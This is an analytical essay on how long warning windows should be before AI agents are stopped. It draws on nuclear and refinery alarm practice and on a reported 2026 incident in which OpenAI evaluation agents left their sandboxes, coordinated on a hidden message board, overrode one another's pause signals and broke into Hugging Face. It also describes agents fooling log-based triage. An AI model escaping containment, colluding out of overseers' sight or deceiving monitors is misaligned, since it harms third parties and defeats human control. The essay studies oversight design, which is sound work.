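Nuclear regulators assume that people may do nothing useful at first. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls for automatic systems to deal with any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. Nobody should need to intervene for about 30 minutes after the safety system starts. A cooling system, for example, needs enough water to last that long without an operator opening another supply.

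The half hour is mainly a requirement on the plant, which must protect itself while the operators think. A driver who receives a transition demand, by contrast, may still be moving at motorway speed. The half-hour figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many indications they don't yet understand. ONR acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

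Regulators disagree about when to start counting the time an operator has to act. The association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event, and ONR from the moment control room staff learn that the safety system has to act. If the instruments took 10 minutes to show a fault, an operator under the European rule could have only 20 minutes left. This delay is usually short in a reactor, but an AI agent may misbehave for days before a monitor detects it. The time allowed for investigation therefore has to start at the alarm, but an estimate of the harm has to include what the agent did before then, from when it began misbehaving.

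ONR's timeline for checking a design comes down to a short inequality. Let *D* be the time operators need to notice and diagnose the fault and plan a response, *A* the time they need to act, and *L* the latest moment at which the safety system can start and still succeed, counted in minutes from the alarm. A design that relies on people then needs

max(30, *D*) + *A* < *L*.

Suppose a crew could diagnose a leak in 20 minutes, and someone would then need 15 minutes to reach a valve and close it. The designer must still allow 30 minutes for the diagnosis, for a total of 45. If the valve must be closed within 40 minutes, it has to close automatically. The 30-minute allowance applies once per accident, and new information doesn't restart it. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests that designers might allow at least 60 minutes for work outside the control room.

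Simple tasks can be an exception. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already in control of the load, can see what is wrong and only ever has to stop. The clinics' engineer could stop the agents just as quickly, but she could also let them carry on, and she needs the rest of her hour to decide which to do.

The rule also lets operators start a safety system before it starts itself, but during the first half hour they should not be able to turn off one that is responding correctly. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why. Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace lost cooling water. Within minutes the operators cut the flow back because a misleading reading suggested that the system was too full. Water was actually escaping through a valve stuck open, and about half the core melted. An engineer on duty should likewise be able to tighten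 a restriction on AI agents at any moment, but should need a colleague's agreement to lift one.

### How error falls with time

Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, contains the best-known estimates of how much extra minutes help. It gives the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event a given time after a clear signal.

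| Minutes after the signal | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Practically certain |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 |

On these figures, having 30 minutes instead of 10 reduces the risk that the crew fails to diagnose the event by a factor of 100, and the next half hour reduces it by only a further factor of 10. If a second abnormal event occurs at about the same time, the crew needs roughly 10 more minutes to diagnose it as reliably as the first. The numbers are round because Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgement, as serious reactor accidents are too rare to supply statistics. They allowed that the true risk at 30 minutes could be ten times higher or lower than their estimate.

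Simulator results are less encouraging. The International HRA Empirical Study tested 14 licensed crews in a control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. The crews had to respond to a ruptured tube in a steam generator, a large vessel in which a reactor's heat turns water into steam. In the basic version, all but one crew isolated the damaged generator within about 20 minutes. In a harder version, a second fault hid the usual signs of the rupture, and half the crews needed more than 25 minutes. The handbook's basic curve gives a failure rate below 1 per cent at 25 minutes, although analysts are supposed to adjust it for difficult conditions.

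Fourteen crews are too few for a precise estimate of the rate, but they were trained and had written procedures for this exact accident. An engineer investigating new behavior by an AI agent has no such procedure, and there is little reason to expect her to be faster.

### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, an explosion injured 26 people, none seriously, and caused around £48 million in damage. The operators had far more time to respond than a train or car driver would have.

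The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated and found that a valve had stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel it couldn't leave, and eventually overwhelmed the pipes leading to the flare. The two operators had no overview on their screens that would have shown them that more was going in than coming out. In the last 11 minutes they had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. Engineers call this an *alarm flood*. HSE concluded that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritised, and that the operators' training had not prepared them for a long and stressful disturbance.

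The operators had no way to tell which alarms mattered. More time might not have helped, since every extra minute would have brought another 25. The clinics' agents could create the same problem if one fault made two hundred of them raise separate alarms. The monitoring program should group those alarms and show the engineer one incident affecting two hundred clinics.

Wrong information can also use up a warning window. In *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, Harel recounts the 1996 crash of Aeroperú Flight 603. Maintenance staff had left tape over the sensors that the aircraft needed to measure its height and speed. The pilots declared an emergency five minutes after take-off, but they were over the sea at night with conflicting alarms, and they crashed 29 minutes into the flight, killing 70 people. An engineer reading logs that an agent has falsified would be in much the same position.

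Gertman, Blackman and colleagues' *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (2005), another handbook for American nuclear analysts, estimates that extra time divides the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 10, while missing or misleading instruments multiply it by 50. These factors are also largely judgements, but it seems right that bad instruments matter more than extra time. ONR likewise tells its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on performance and may not be the main one.

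People who only monitor a system are at a further disadvantage. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Harel, drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, notes that automation also hides how it reaches its results and lets people's skills fade. When the page arrives, the engineer may not have placed a medical order herself for a year. She has to reconstruct what normal behaviour looks like before she can judge whether the agent's is abnormal.

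The engineer must then be willing to stop the system. One cause HSE listed for the Milford Haven accident was that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Restarting a refinery unit is slow and expensive, and at each moment the next adjustment might have fixed the problem. ONR wants operators' training to emphasise decisions because the actions are rare and can be costly to the business. An engineer who cuts off two hundred clinics over a false alarm will have to explain herself the next morning. She will probably hesitate less if the company has told her in writing that it expects some false stops.

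### When most alarms are false

In the cases so far, the alarm was about a real fault. With AI agents, most alarms may be false, even if the detector is very good. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks, or *runs*, a day, of which one is dangerous. Its detector catches 90 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

The 9,999 harmless runs produce about 10 false alarms a day, and the dangerous run produces 0.9 true ones on average. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

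0.9 / (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8 per cent.

Expecting closer to 90 per cent of flagged runs to be dangerous is what statisticians call *base-rate neglect*, because it ignores how rare dangerous runs are. Raising the detector's catch rate to 100 per cent would increase the share only to 9 per cent, while cutting its false-flag rate to 0.01 per cent would increase it to almost half.

If a team needs 30 minutes per alarm, the time OpenAI allows for its own check, the 10.9 alarms a day take about 5.4 team-hours. One team on duty around the clock could manage that. But if the alarms come at random, more than a fifth will arrive while the team is busy with an earlier one, and part of their warning windows will pass before anyone looks at them.

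The team will also learn that alarms are usually false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. Most people answered roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true. Engineers whose job is to answer alarms may do better, but when only 8 per cent of alarms are true, they will be strongly tempted to close the case after a quick look.

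If the company grows to a million runs a day, and dangerous runs grow with it to 100, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms and 90 true ones each day. The share of real alarms is still 8 per cent, but checking all the alarms takes 545 team-hours a day, enough to keep 23 teams working day and night. The other 10 dangerous runs raise no alarm. If the extra runs were all harmless, leaving one dangerous run a day, the teams would have nearly as much work, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

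### Letting software sort the alarms

Most companies can't realistically keep 23 teams on duty day and night, so this one would probably need *automated triage*, a second program that checks each alarm and selects which ones people should see. It can process a long log in seconds, and its performance doesn't drop overnight. Suppose it dismisses 90 per cent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the real ones.

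| Per day, in the invented company | 10,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms that reach people | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alarms that reach people | 0.9 | 90 | 85.5 |
| Share of those alarms that are real | 8% | 8% | 46% |
| Team-hours of checking | 5.4 | 545 | 93 |
| Dangerous runs that no person sees | 0.1 | 10 | 14.5 |

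The workload falls by more than four-fifths, and nearly half of the alarms now merit the team's attention, but about an additional four or five dangerous runs go undetected each day. This tradeoff is worthwhile if it lets teams check alarms carefully instead of hurriedly. The remaining alarms still require four teams working around the clock.

The company can recover some of that loss by automatically pausing every flagged run before the triage program checks it. This scales much better than human checking, because it interrupts 0.1 per cent of harmless runs whether there are ten thousand or a million. The triage program then determines which runs may continue. Any run it can't classify confidently stays paused until a person has time to review it, which inconveniences the customer somewhat but prevents the agent from doing anything further.

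Triage can't catch the 10 dangerous runs that raised no alarm, because the triage program reads only the runs that the first program flagged. The company could have it read every run, but if both programs use the same logs or come from the same model, it may well miss what the first missed. The 5 per cent in the example also depends on the triage program not being fooled by whatever made a run dangerous. An agent that writes a plausible explanation into its log might get the triage program to dismiss the alarm, and the same trick would then work on every alarm of that kind.

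Random checks by people are a weak remedy. Among nearly a million unflagged runs, 10 are dangerous, so a team that inspected 1,000 a day would find a dangerous one about every hundred days. At half an hour per run, that would take almost as much time as checking all the original alarms by hand. Looking at different evidence is more promising. The clinics' bank has its own list of payments, which the agents can't edit, and a simple program could compare it with the orders that clinics have confirmed. The program would flag a $4,000 payment to an unfamiliar firm even if the agent's log looked innocent, but only after the money had left.

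## How long should a warning window be, and what should happen when it ends?

A warning window is only part of the time between the start of dangerous behaviour and the moment the system stops. Let *D* be the time until the alarm, *W* the warning window, *S* the time the stop takes to work and *T* the time to harm. The procedure prevents the harm only if

*D* + *W* + *S* < *T*.

Suppose the clinics' agent starts misbehaving at 1.45 p.m., the alarm comes at 2, the window ends at 3 and the stop takes a minute. The agent is stopped 76 minutes after it began misbehaving, so the procedure prevents any harm that takes longer than that. If the agent needs only 40 minutes to do harm, the window has to be shorter than 24 minutes. If it needs only 15, no window is short enough, because even a stop triggered at the alarm takes effect a minute too late.

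### Process safety time

Engineers in oil refining and chemicals call *T* the *process safety time*. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the time from a failure of the process or its controls to the hazardous event that follows if nothing intervenes. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, takes this definition from an international standard. According to a note to the definition, the safety system should be fast enough even under worst-case conditions.

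Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for British safety engineers, instead starts the clock when the automatic protection should trip, because nobody may be able to say when the fault began. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade journal, uses both starting points and subtracts the time before the trip point to find how much is left for the response. Either starting point works for an AI service if the company uses it for both the time to harm and its own response. A company that measured the time to harm from the first misbehaviour, but its own response only from the alarm, would overestimate its available time by *D* minutes.

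In a plant, engineers can often calculate the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016, *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*) divide the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by the rate of change. One of their cases is a gas compressor with an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by an illustrative 4°C a minute, the operators would have 10 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow checked their estimates in a simulation of the plant. In all three of their cases, the time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends as the minimum for a person to respond to a safety alarm, and they concluded that an alarm could not count as protection there.

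Even when an operator has enough time to respond, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the alarm and the operator together as cutting the risk by a factor of at most 10. A company that claims a larger reduction has to manage the whole alarm system, including the operator, under the stricter standard for automatic safety systems.

A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden explains that the margin allows for ageing, as valves stick and fouled sensors respond more slowly. It is enough to cover a response that slows by about 7 per cent a year for ten years. He finds the rule somewhat arbitrary, because many parts slow far less.

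An AI service needs the margin both because the response may slow as alarms multiply and because the time to harm can fall. The time to harm rarely falls in a plant whose vessels and pipes stay the same size. If a new AI model can do the same damage in half the time, the upgrade uses up the entire margin immediately.

### Slowing the AI to fit the budget

When the sum is too large, shortening the warning window may not help much, because other items in the sum may be longer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a generic AI developer based on public documents, mostly those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its monitoring software examines a coding agent's work after the session ends, and a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes later. Some sessions last a day. If an agent did something dangerous in the first hour of an eight-hour session, a person would learn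 of it more than seven hours later, and halving an hour-long warning window would make little difference to the total.

The paper's constraint SC-6a, which requires oversight to be faster than the AI, amounts to the time budget. If oversight is too slow, SC-6b requires the system to detect the gap and either slow the AI's execution or hold back its outputs until oversight can keep up. If losses have already occurred, a further constraint requires halting the AI, auditing everything it did during the gap, and changing the design before it resumes.

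Throttling has the same weakness as any cap on use, but holding outputs back works even against a single large payment. If every payment waited 90 minutes in a queue that the agents could not override, the clinics' 76-minute procedure would finish before any payment went out. The company could exempt payments to known suppliers so that an urgent insulin order could still go out at once.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) relies on such a queue in its safety argument for a coding agent. The argument includes a promise to take the agent down if anyone confirms that it is scheming. The paper also addresses the objection that harmful code could reach a product first. No code goes anywhere important until it has passed review, so a slow review delays the project while the code stays unreleased. Some scheming will still be discovered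 after the agent's code has left the queue. The developer then traces everything the agent has contributed since the last point known to be clean, and withdraws it until someone has checked it again.

Some evidence suggests that holding actions back would help in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures by AI agents, puts 60 of 695 cases in a category where people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop the action, because the agent either finished before anyone could reasonably react or never paused for approval. A longer warning window would not have helped in either situation, but a queue would have created the missing pause.

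Software can also carry out part of the response. *AIR* (2026) describes an automated incident-response system for agents. It measures the time to decide whether an incident has happened separately from the time to contain it and repair the damage. Deciding took only a small fraction of the agents' total running time. A company that recorded both times for its own service would know which one to shorten.

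### A model of the best window

The budget gives the longest window that could work, but a shorter one may be better. It also treats the time to harm as known, when harm may come early or late. The model below is a simple illustration with invented figures, and no standard prescribes it.

An alarm is real with probability *p*. A real danger causes harm *H*, which arrives at a constant rate *λ*, so the mean time to harm, counted from the alarm, is 1/*λ*. Engineers clear false alarms at a rate *μ*, taking 1/*μ* on average. If nobody has cleared the alarm by the end of the window, the system stops, and a needless stop costs *C*. The expected loss from a window of length *w* is

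*pH*(1 − e^(−*λw*)) + (1 − *p*)*C*e^(−*μw*).

The first part is the harm that arrives before the window ends, and it grows as the window gets longer. The second is the cost of stopping for false alarms that nobody has cleared in time, which shrinks. The best window is the point at which one more minute adds as much expected harm as it saves in needless stops. If engineers clear false alarms faster than harm arrives (*μ* > *λ*), that point is

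*w* = ln[(1 − *p*)*Cμ* / (*pHλ*)] / (*μ* − *λ*),

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose 5 per cent of alarms are real, the loss from harm is 100 times the loss from a needless stop, and engineers take 10 minutes on average to clear a false alarm. The losses in the table are multiples of *C*.

| Mean time to harm | Best window | Loss with the best window | Loss with a 25-minute window | Loss with a one-hour window |
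|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | about 25 minutes | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 1 hour | about 1.6 minutes | 0.94 | 1.78 | 3.16 |
| 30 minutes | none | 0.95 | 2.91 | 4.33 |

The loss from stopping at once is 0.95 in every row, because 95 per cent of the stops are needless. When the mean time to harm is an hour, the best window barely reduces the loss compared with no window. When the mean is below about 53 minutes, the best window is zero, even though engineers clear the average false alarm in ten minutes. A window shorter than the mean time to harm can therefore still be too long, because harm sometimes arrives much sooner than average.

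The best window is also shorter when more of the alarms are real. In the previous section's invented company, automated triage raised the share of real alarms from 8 to 46 per cent. With that share here, the best window would be zero even if the mean time to harm were 10 hours. That seems right, since a team has little reason to wait when nearly half its alarms are real and each real one could cost a hundred times as much as a stop.

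Operators may not pay for all the harm of a late stop, which could lead them to choose a much longer window. An operator who would pay for only a tenth of the harm would act as if *H* were 10*C*. With a mean time to harm of one hour, the best window for that operator would be 29 minutes instead of 1.6.

In the model, a real danger continues until the window ends. In practice, an engineer may recognise it and stop the system earlier, which makes a long window less dangerous. If engineers confirmed real dangers after 20 minutes on average, the best window in the first row would rise from 25 minutes to 50. The model also leaves out the possibility that engineers clear a real alarm by mistake.

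The formula also assumes that stopping works. That assumption is not safe, since *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports agents that carried on after users had tried to interrupt them. If half of all stops failed, the formula would give a window of 32 minutes instead of 25, because there would be less to gain from stopping. The arithmetic is correct, but the company should repair the stop rather than lengthen the window.

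The cost of a needless stop, *C*, is also hard to estimate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out that a false alarm can erode trust, making people less likely to order or obey a justified stop later. *C* should include this loss of trust, but I doubt any company could quantify it.

### What happens if nobody decides

In the model, the system stops when the window ends unless somebody has cleared the alarm. The clinics' rule and the 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted in August work the same way. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the system to keep running. If the system instead continued unless somebody ordered a stop, the burden would fall on the person who suspects danger, who would have to persuade colleagues with incomplete evidence, possibly in the middle of the night.

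A small extension of the model shows roughly how much the default matters. The mean time to harm is again 10 hours, and engineers take 20 minutes on average to confirm a real danger. If somebody works on every alarm until it is settled, stopping by default after 50 minutes and continuing by default lead to nearly the same loss, about 0.16*C* per alarm. If one page in ten is never answered, the loss is about 0.27*C* when the system stops by default and 0.65*C* when it continues. Stopping by default mainly protects against alarms that nobody answers, so a company that trusts its night shift will tend to undervalue it.

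Continuing can still be the better default when stopping is itself dangerous. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose controller should not be disabled while the car is moving. If the only choices were to stop at once or never, continuing would have the lower expected loss whenever *pH* was less than (1 − *p*)*C*. If 5 per cent of alarms were real, this would be true when the harm was less than 19 times the loss from a needless stop. A hospital system whose sudden loss could kill patients might meet that condition, but an ordering service with a working telephone line would not. The paper's solution is a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, which reduces the loss from stopping enough to make it the default again.

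Their paper also describes a third arrangement, in which permission to run lapses unless it is renewed. A developer deploys the AI system for a limited time, and if the system has not passed verification again by the end, it shuts down or moves to a safe mode. The burden of proof is therefore always on the developer, whether or not there has been an alarm. Unlike the other two defaults, this could catch some of the dangerous runs that no monitor flags.

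For Dalrymple and colleagues, verification requires a mathematical description of how the AI affects the world, called a world model, and a proof that the AI meets a safety specification within that model, or at least a limit on the probability that it does not. A short period makes this easier because the proof has to cover fewer steps. If the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For *ε* = 0.001, this minimum is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. Renewing a 100-step permission ten times does not remove the risk of a 1,000-step run unless people use what they have learned to correct the world model at each renewal.

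Proofs of this kind seem far off for agents that deal with clinics, suppliers and banks, so a renewal would have to rest on weaker evidence, such as recent tests, a sample of runs that people have read, and a comparison with the bank's list of payments. The automatic renewals described earlier, which extend an agent's permissions for a few minutes at a time, show only that the controlling service is working. In a monthly renewal, people could judge whether the agents still deserve those permissions. But after three years of uneventful renewals, somebody will sign the next one without reading it.

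The clinics' company can combine the arrangements. Its agents' permission to make payments could expire every month unless two people renewed it, and also after any alarm that nobody cleared. The agents could keep looking up old orders unless somebody objected, since lookups can do little damage.

### When one incident makes the next more likely

The window model treats each alarm as if nothing had happened before it. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) start instead from the observation that one mistake by an agent can lead to another. In one of their examples, a coding agent looked for a file in the wrong place about five minutes into a session. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the code for that step.

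They describe such clusters with a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In simplified form, the rate at time *t* is

*r*(*t*) = *b* + (1 − *e*) Σ *φ*(*t* − *tᵢ*).

Here *b* is the rate of incidents when there have been no earlier ones, and *φ* is the extra rate caused by an incident at time *tᵢ*, which fades over time. A human supervisor's checking effort *e*, between 0 and 1, reduces this extra rate but does not change *b*.

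Yan and colleagues tested whether history helps predict errors by comparing models with and without it on records of real coding agents. History improved the predictions in 78 held-out sessions. The evidence is thin, since those sessions contained only 52 incidents, 23 of which followed an earlier one, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

Yan and colleagues mainly study a switching problem, in which either the AI runs a project alone or a person directs the project with the AI's help. The person is more reliable but costs more, and each handover has its own cost. The supervisor must decide how urgently to take control, how carefully to check, and when to hand control back. The researchers trained a program to make these decisions in a simulated project, using a score that combined the value of the work with the costs of operation, risk and handovers.

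The program scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. When the AI started in charge, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for the AI alone and −93.3 for an approximate benchmark with full information. It switched to human control more readily after incidents, and back to the AI more readily after a quiet spell. The amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly incidents triggered one another. With the AI in charge at the start, the person ran the project for 0.9 per cent of the time at half the normal strength of this effect, 46.4 per cent at normal strength and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times normal strength.

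This suggests that the warning window should be shorter when a second alarm comes soon after a first, because harm is then likely to arrive faster. It is also a reason not to restore an agent's permissions as soon as its work looks normal, since the risk may still be elevated.

The program's choices are best only for the costs it was given. When Yan and colleagues raised the fixed cost of human control from 75 to 125 per cent of its normal level, the human share fell from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent, and the average number of incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2. A company could get the same result by understaffing its night shift, if that made supervision too expensive.

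The model's largest omission for a staged shutdown is detection delay. Its supervisor learns of incidents promptly, while a real one may learn of them hours later, after several more have occurred. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delay could let incidents accumulate and make continuous supervision more valuable, but leave the question to future work. They also exclude emergency stops. Their supervisor controls only the rate of switching, so a takeover comes after a random wait. At the highest rate allowed in the simulation, the average wait is about 3 per cent of the project's length, or about 15 minutes in an eight-hour shift. That may be acceptable for deciding who should run a project, but stopping a dangerous payment requires an immediate, automatic cutoff.

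### When nobody knows the time to harm

All of these calculations need an estimate of the time to harm, and an AI agent has no equivalent of a compressor's temperature rising towards a known limit. It is hard even to agree on when somebody should step in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained people used the same written criteria to mark where they would have interrupted a programming agent during a sequence of 56 actions. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test covered only one sequence, in which the agent was struggling with a bug, and people might agree more readily about dangerous behaviour. Still, a company should not assume that two engineers would start a warning window at the same moment.

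A company can estimate how quickly an agent could cause harm by building a copy of the service with imaginary money and having a test agent do as much damage as it can, as fast as it can. The company should then plan around the fastest run instead of the average. Even the fastest run gives only an upper limit on the shortest time to harm, because another agent might find a quicker route.

Uncertainty about the time to harm is a reason for a shorter window. Suppose the mean time to harm is equally likely to be 10 hours or 30 minutes. The best window would be 25 minutes if it were known to be 10 hours, and zero if it were known to be 30 minutes. With the figures used above, the best window under uncertainty is just over one minute, not the average of about 12. It is so short because waiting too long in the 30-minute case is far worse than stopping too soon in the 10-hour case.

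The estimate also goes out of date. If each new model halved the mean time to harm, starting from 10 hours, the best window would shrink from 25 minutes to 18, then 11, then 4, and with the fourth new model there would be no window. If engineers still need ten minutes to clear a false alarm, each halving shortens the window by about seven minutes. Clearing alarms faster would help, but engineers are unlikely to double their speed with every new model.

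The remaining remedies are the two in SC-6b, throttling the AI and holding back its outputs. Both lengthen the time to harm without requiring people to think faster. If a restriction at the moment of the alarm raised the mean time to harm from 30 minutes to 10 hours, the best window would increase from zero to 25 minutes, and the expected loss would fall from 0.95*C* to 0.28*C*, plus any losses from the restriction itself. Those include lost speed, and speed is often the reason for using an agent.

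*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* warns of a "model swap discontinuity", in which a new model arrives overnight while the monitoring still suits the old one. A company can prepare for this by ending the warning window when the model it was designed for is replaced. Until tests of the new model justify a new window, any alarm about a payment or another irreversible action would shut the system down immediately. This will be most disruptive in the first weeks after an upgrade, when monitors tuned to the old model are likely to raise the most false alarms.

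## How did warnings and shutdown work in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident?

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack with a timeline precise to the minute. The timeline shows how much time passed between each warning and the resulting decision, which outsiders can rarely work out for an AI incident.

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure what the models could do at their best. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in a shared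 internal service that supplied software, found their way to the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face to look for help with the test. An internal research model, never meant for release, did most of this.

The table shows the number of days from each warning to 11 July, when agents first took secret data from Hugging Face, and to 20 July, when OpenAI contained them. The date of the first sighting is approximate.

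| Warning | Response | Days to first theft | Days to containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | None recorded | 46 | 55 |
| 27 June: a security monitor detects agents probing the internal network | Staff investigate and advise that the run need not stop | 14 | 23 |
| 5 July: a second alert follows the failure of the shared service | Staff take the service offline; tests resume on 7 July | 6 | 15 |
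| 16 July: Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data are affected | Five days too late | 4 |
| 19 July: a monitor detects unusual use of internal accounts | Staff begin stopping the runs that afternoon | Eight days too late | 1 |

### May: a sighting that started no clock

On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the notes became a message board. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the shared service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

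That team had noticed the two facts that later mattered most. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the sighting opened a warning window or reached anyone with authority to stop the run, and the training continued by default.

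The delay may also have changed the model. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that the more serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. The agents that built a new message board in July had trained during the weeks when the old one was available. Stopping late during training can therefore do harm beyond the immediate damage, because the model may learn from behaviour that nobody stopped, and the time budget does not account for this.

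### 27 June: the right diagnosis and no stop

On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the shared service. The next day, a security monitor reported a *port sweep*, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. The responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

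Diagnosis takes a reactor crew longest, and the responders in this incident got much of it right. OpenAI does not explain the advice that followed. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so most of its alerts will be harmless. The staff needed to ask whether the agents were attacking the target in their task or OpenAI's own network, and the staff's findings already pointed to OpenAI's network. They may not have known about the administrator rights, since OpenAI first describes finding evidence of those on 5 July.

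It is unclear who could have stopped the run against the on-call staff's advice. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including the right to pause or terminate activity, which suggests that these rights were not clear enough in June. The run continued for another week, and from 29 June the agents were running their own commands on the shared service.

### 5 July: a repaired service and the same agents

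That week ended when the agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Staff restoring it the next day noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 7.50 p.m. (all times are UTC). They found an administrator account that no staff member had authorised, which was much stronger evidence than a port sweep. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 1.16 a.m., less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

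The shutdown was partial and fairly quick, but its weakness was the restart. OpenAI blocked the weak points it had found, reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. These steps repaired the service but did not address the agents' readiness to attack it. Rebuilding the service had also erased the message board as a side effect.

There was some evidence of trouble before the restart. The timeline includes three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, although OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed them at the time. At 12.06 a.m. on 8 July, no more than about a day after the restart, agents were on the internet again.

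A restart criterion about the agents' behaviour might have caught this. OpenAI could have run a trial and had someone read the logs for a day before launching the full test. The trial would have needed at least a few hundred agents to be informative, because only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched joined the new message board.

The Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had let evaluations continue after both alerts. His complaint is slightly unfair about the second alert, which interrupted the hacking tests for a day or two. But the condition for restarting the tests seems to have been that the service was working.

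### The attack, and who noticed it

The independent account of the next few days is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read the agents' messages and analysed about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, so OpenAI is the main source on how its staff handled the alerts.

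METR found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On the morning of 10 July, agents shared working credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users. They first obtained secret data from Hugging Face's servers at 4.38 a.m. on 11 July, and ran their first command there at 4.07 p.m. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator-level control across several groups of servers.

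OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, and there is no sign that anyone there deliberately stopped it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of the 13th.

Agents also had signals for stopping one another, including HOLD, VETO and STOP. In an exchange that OpenAI quotes, one agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline. A company can't rely on its agents to report problems to a person. In this incident, agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task, but none alerted a person, as Casar points out.

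The next warning came from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a worried customer. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's shared service. If the companies' security teams had already been in contact and routinely exchanged such addresses, they could have made the link a few days sooner, though by then this could only have limited further damage.

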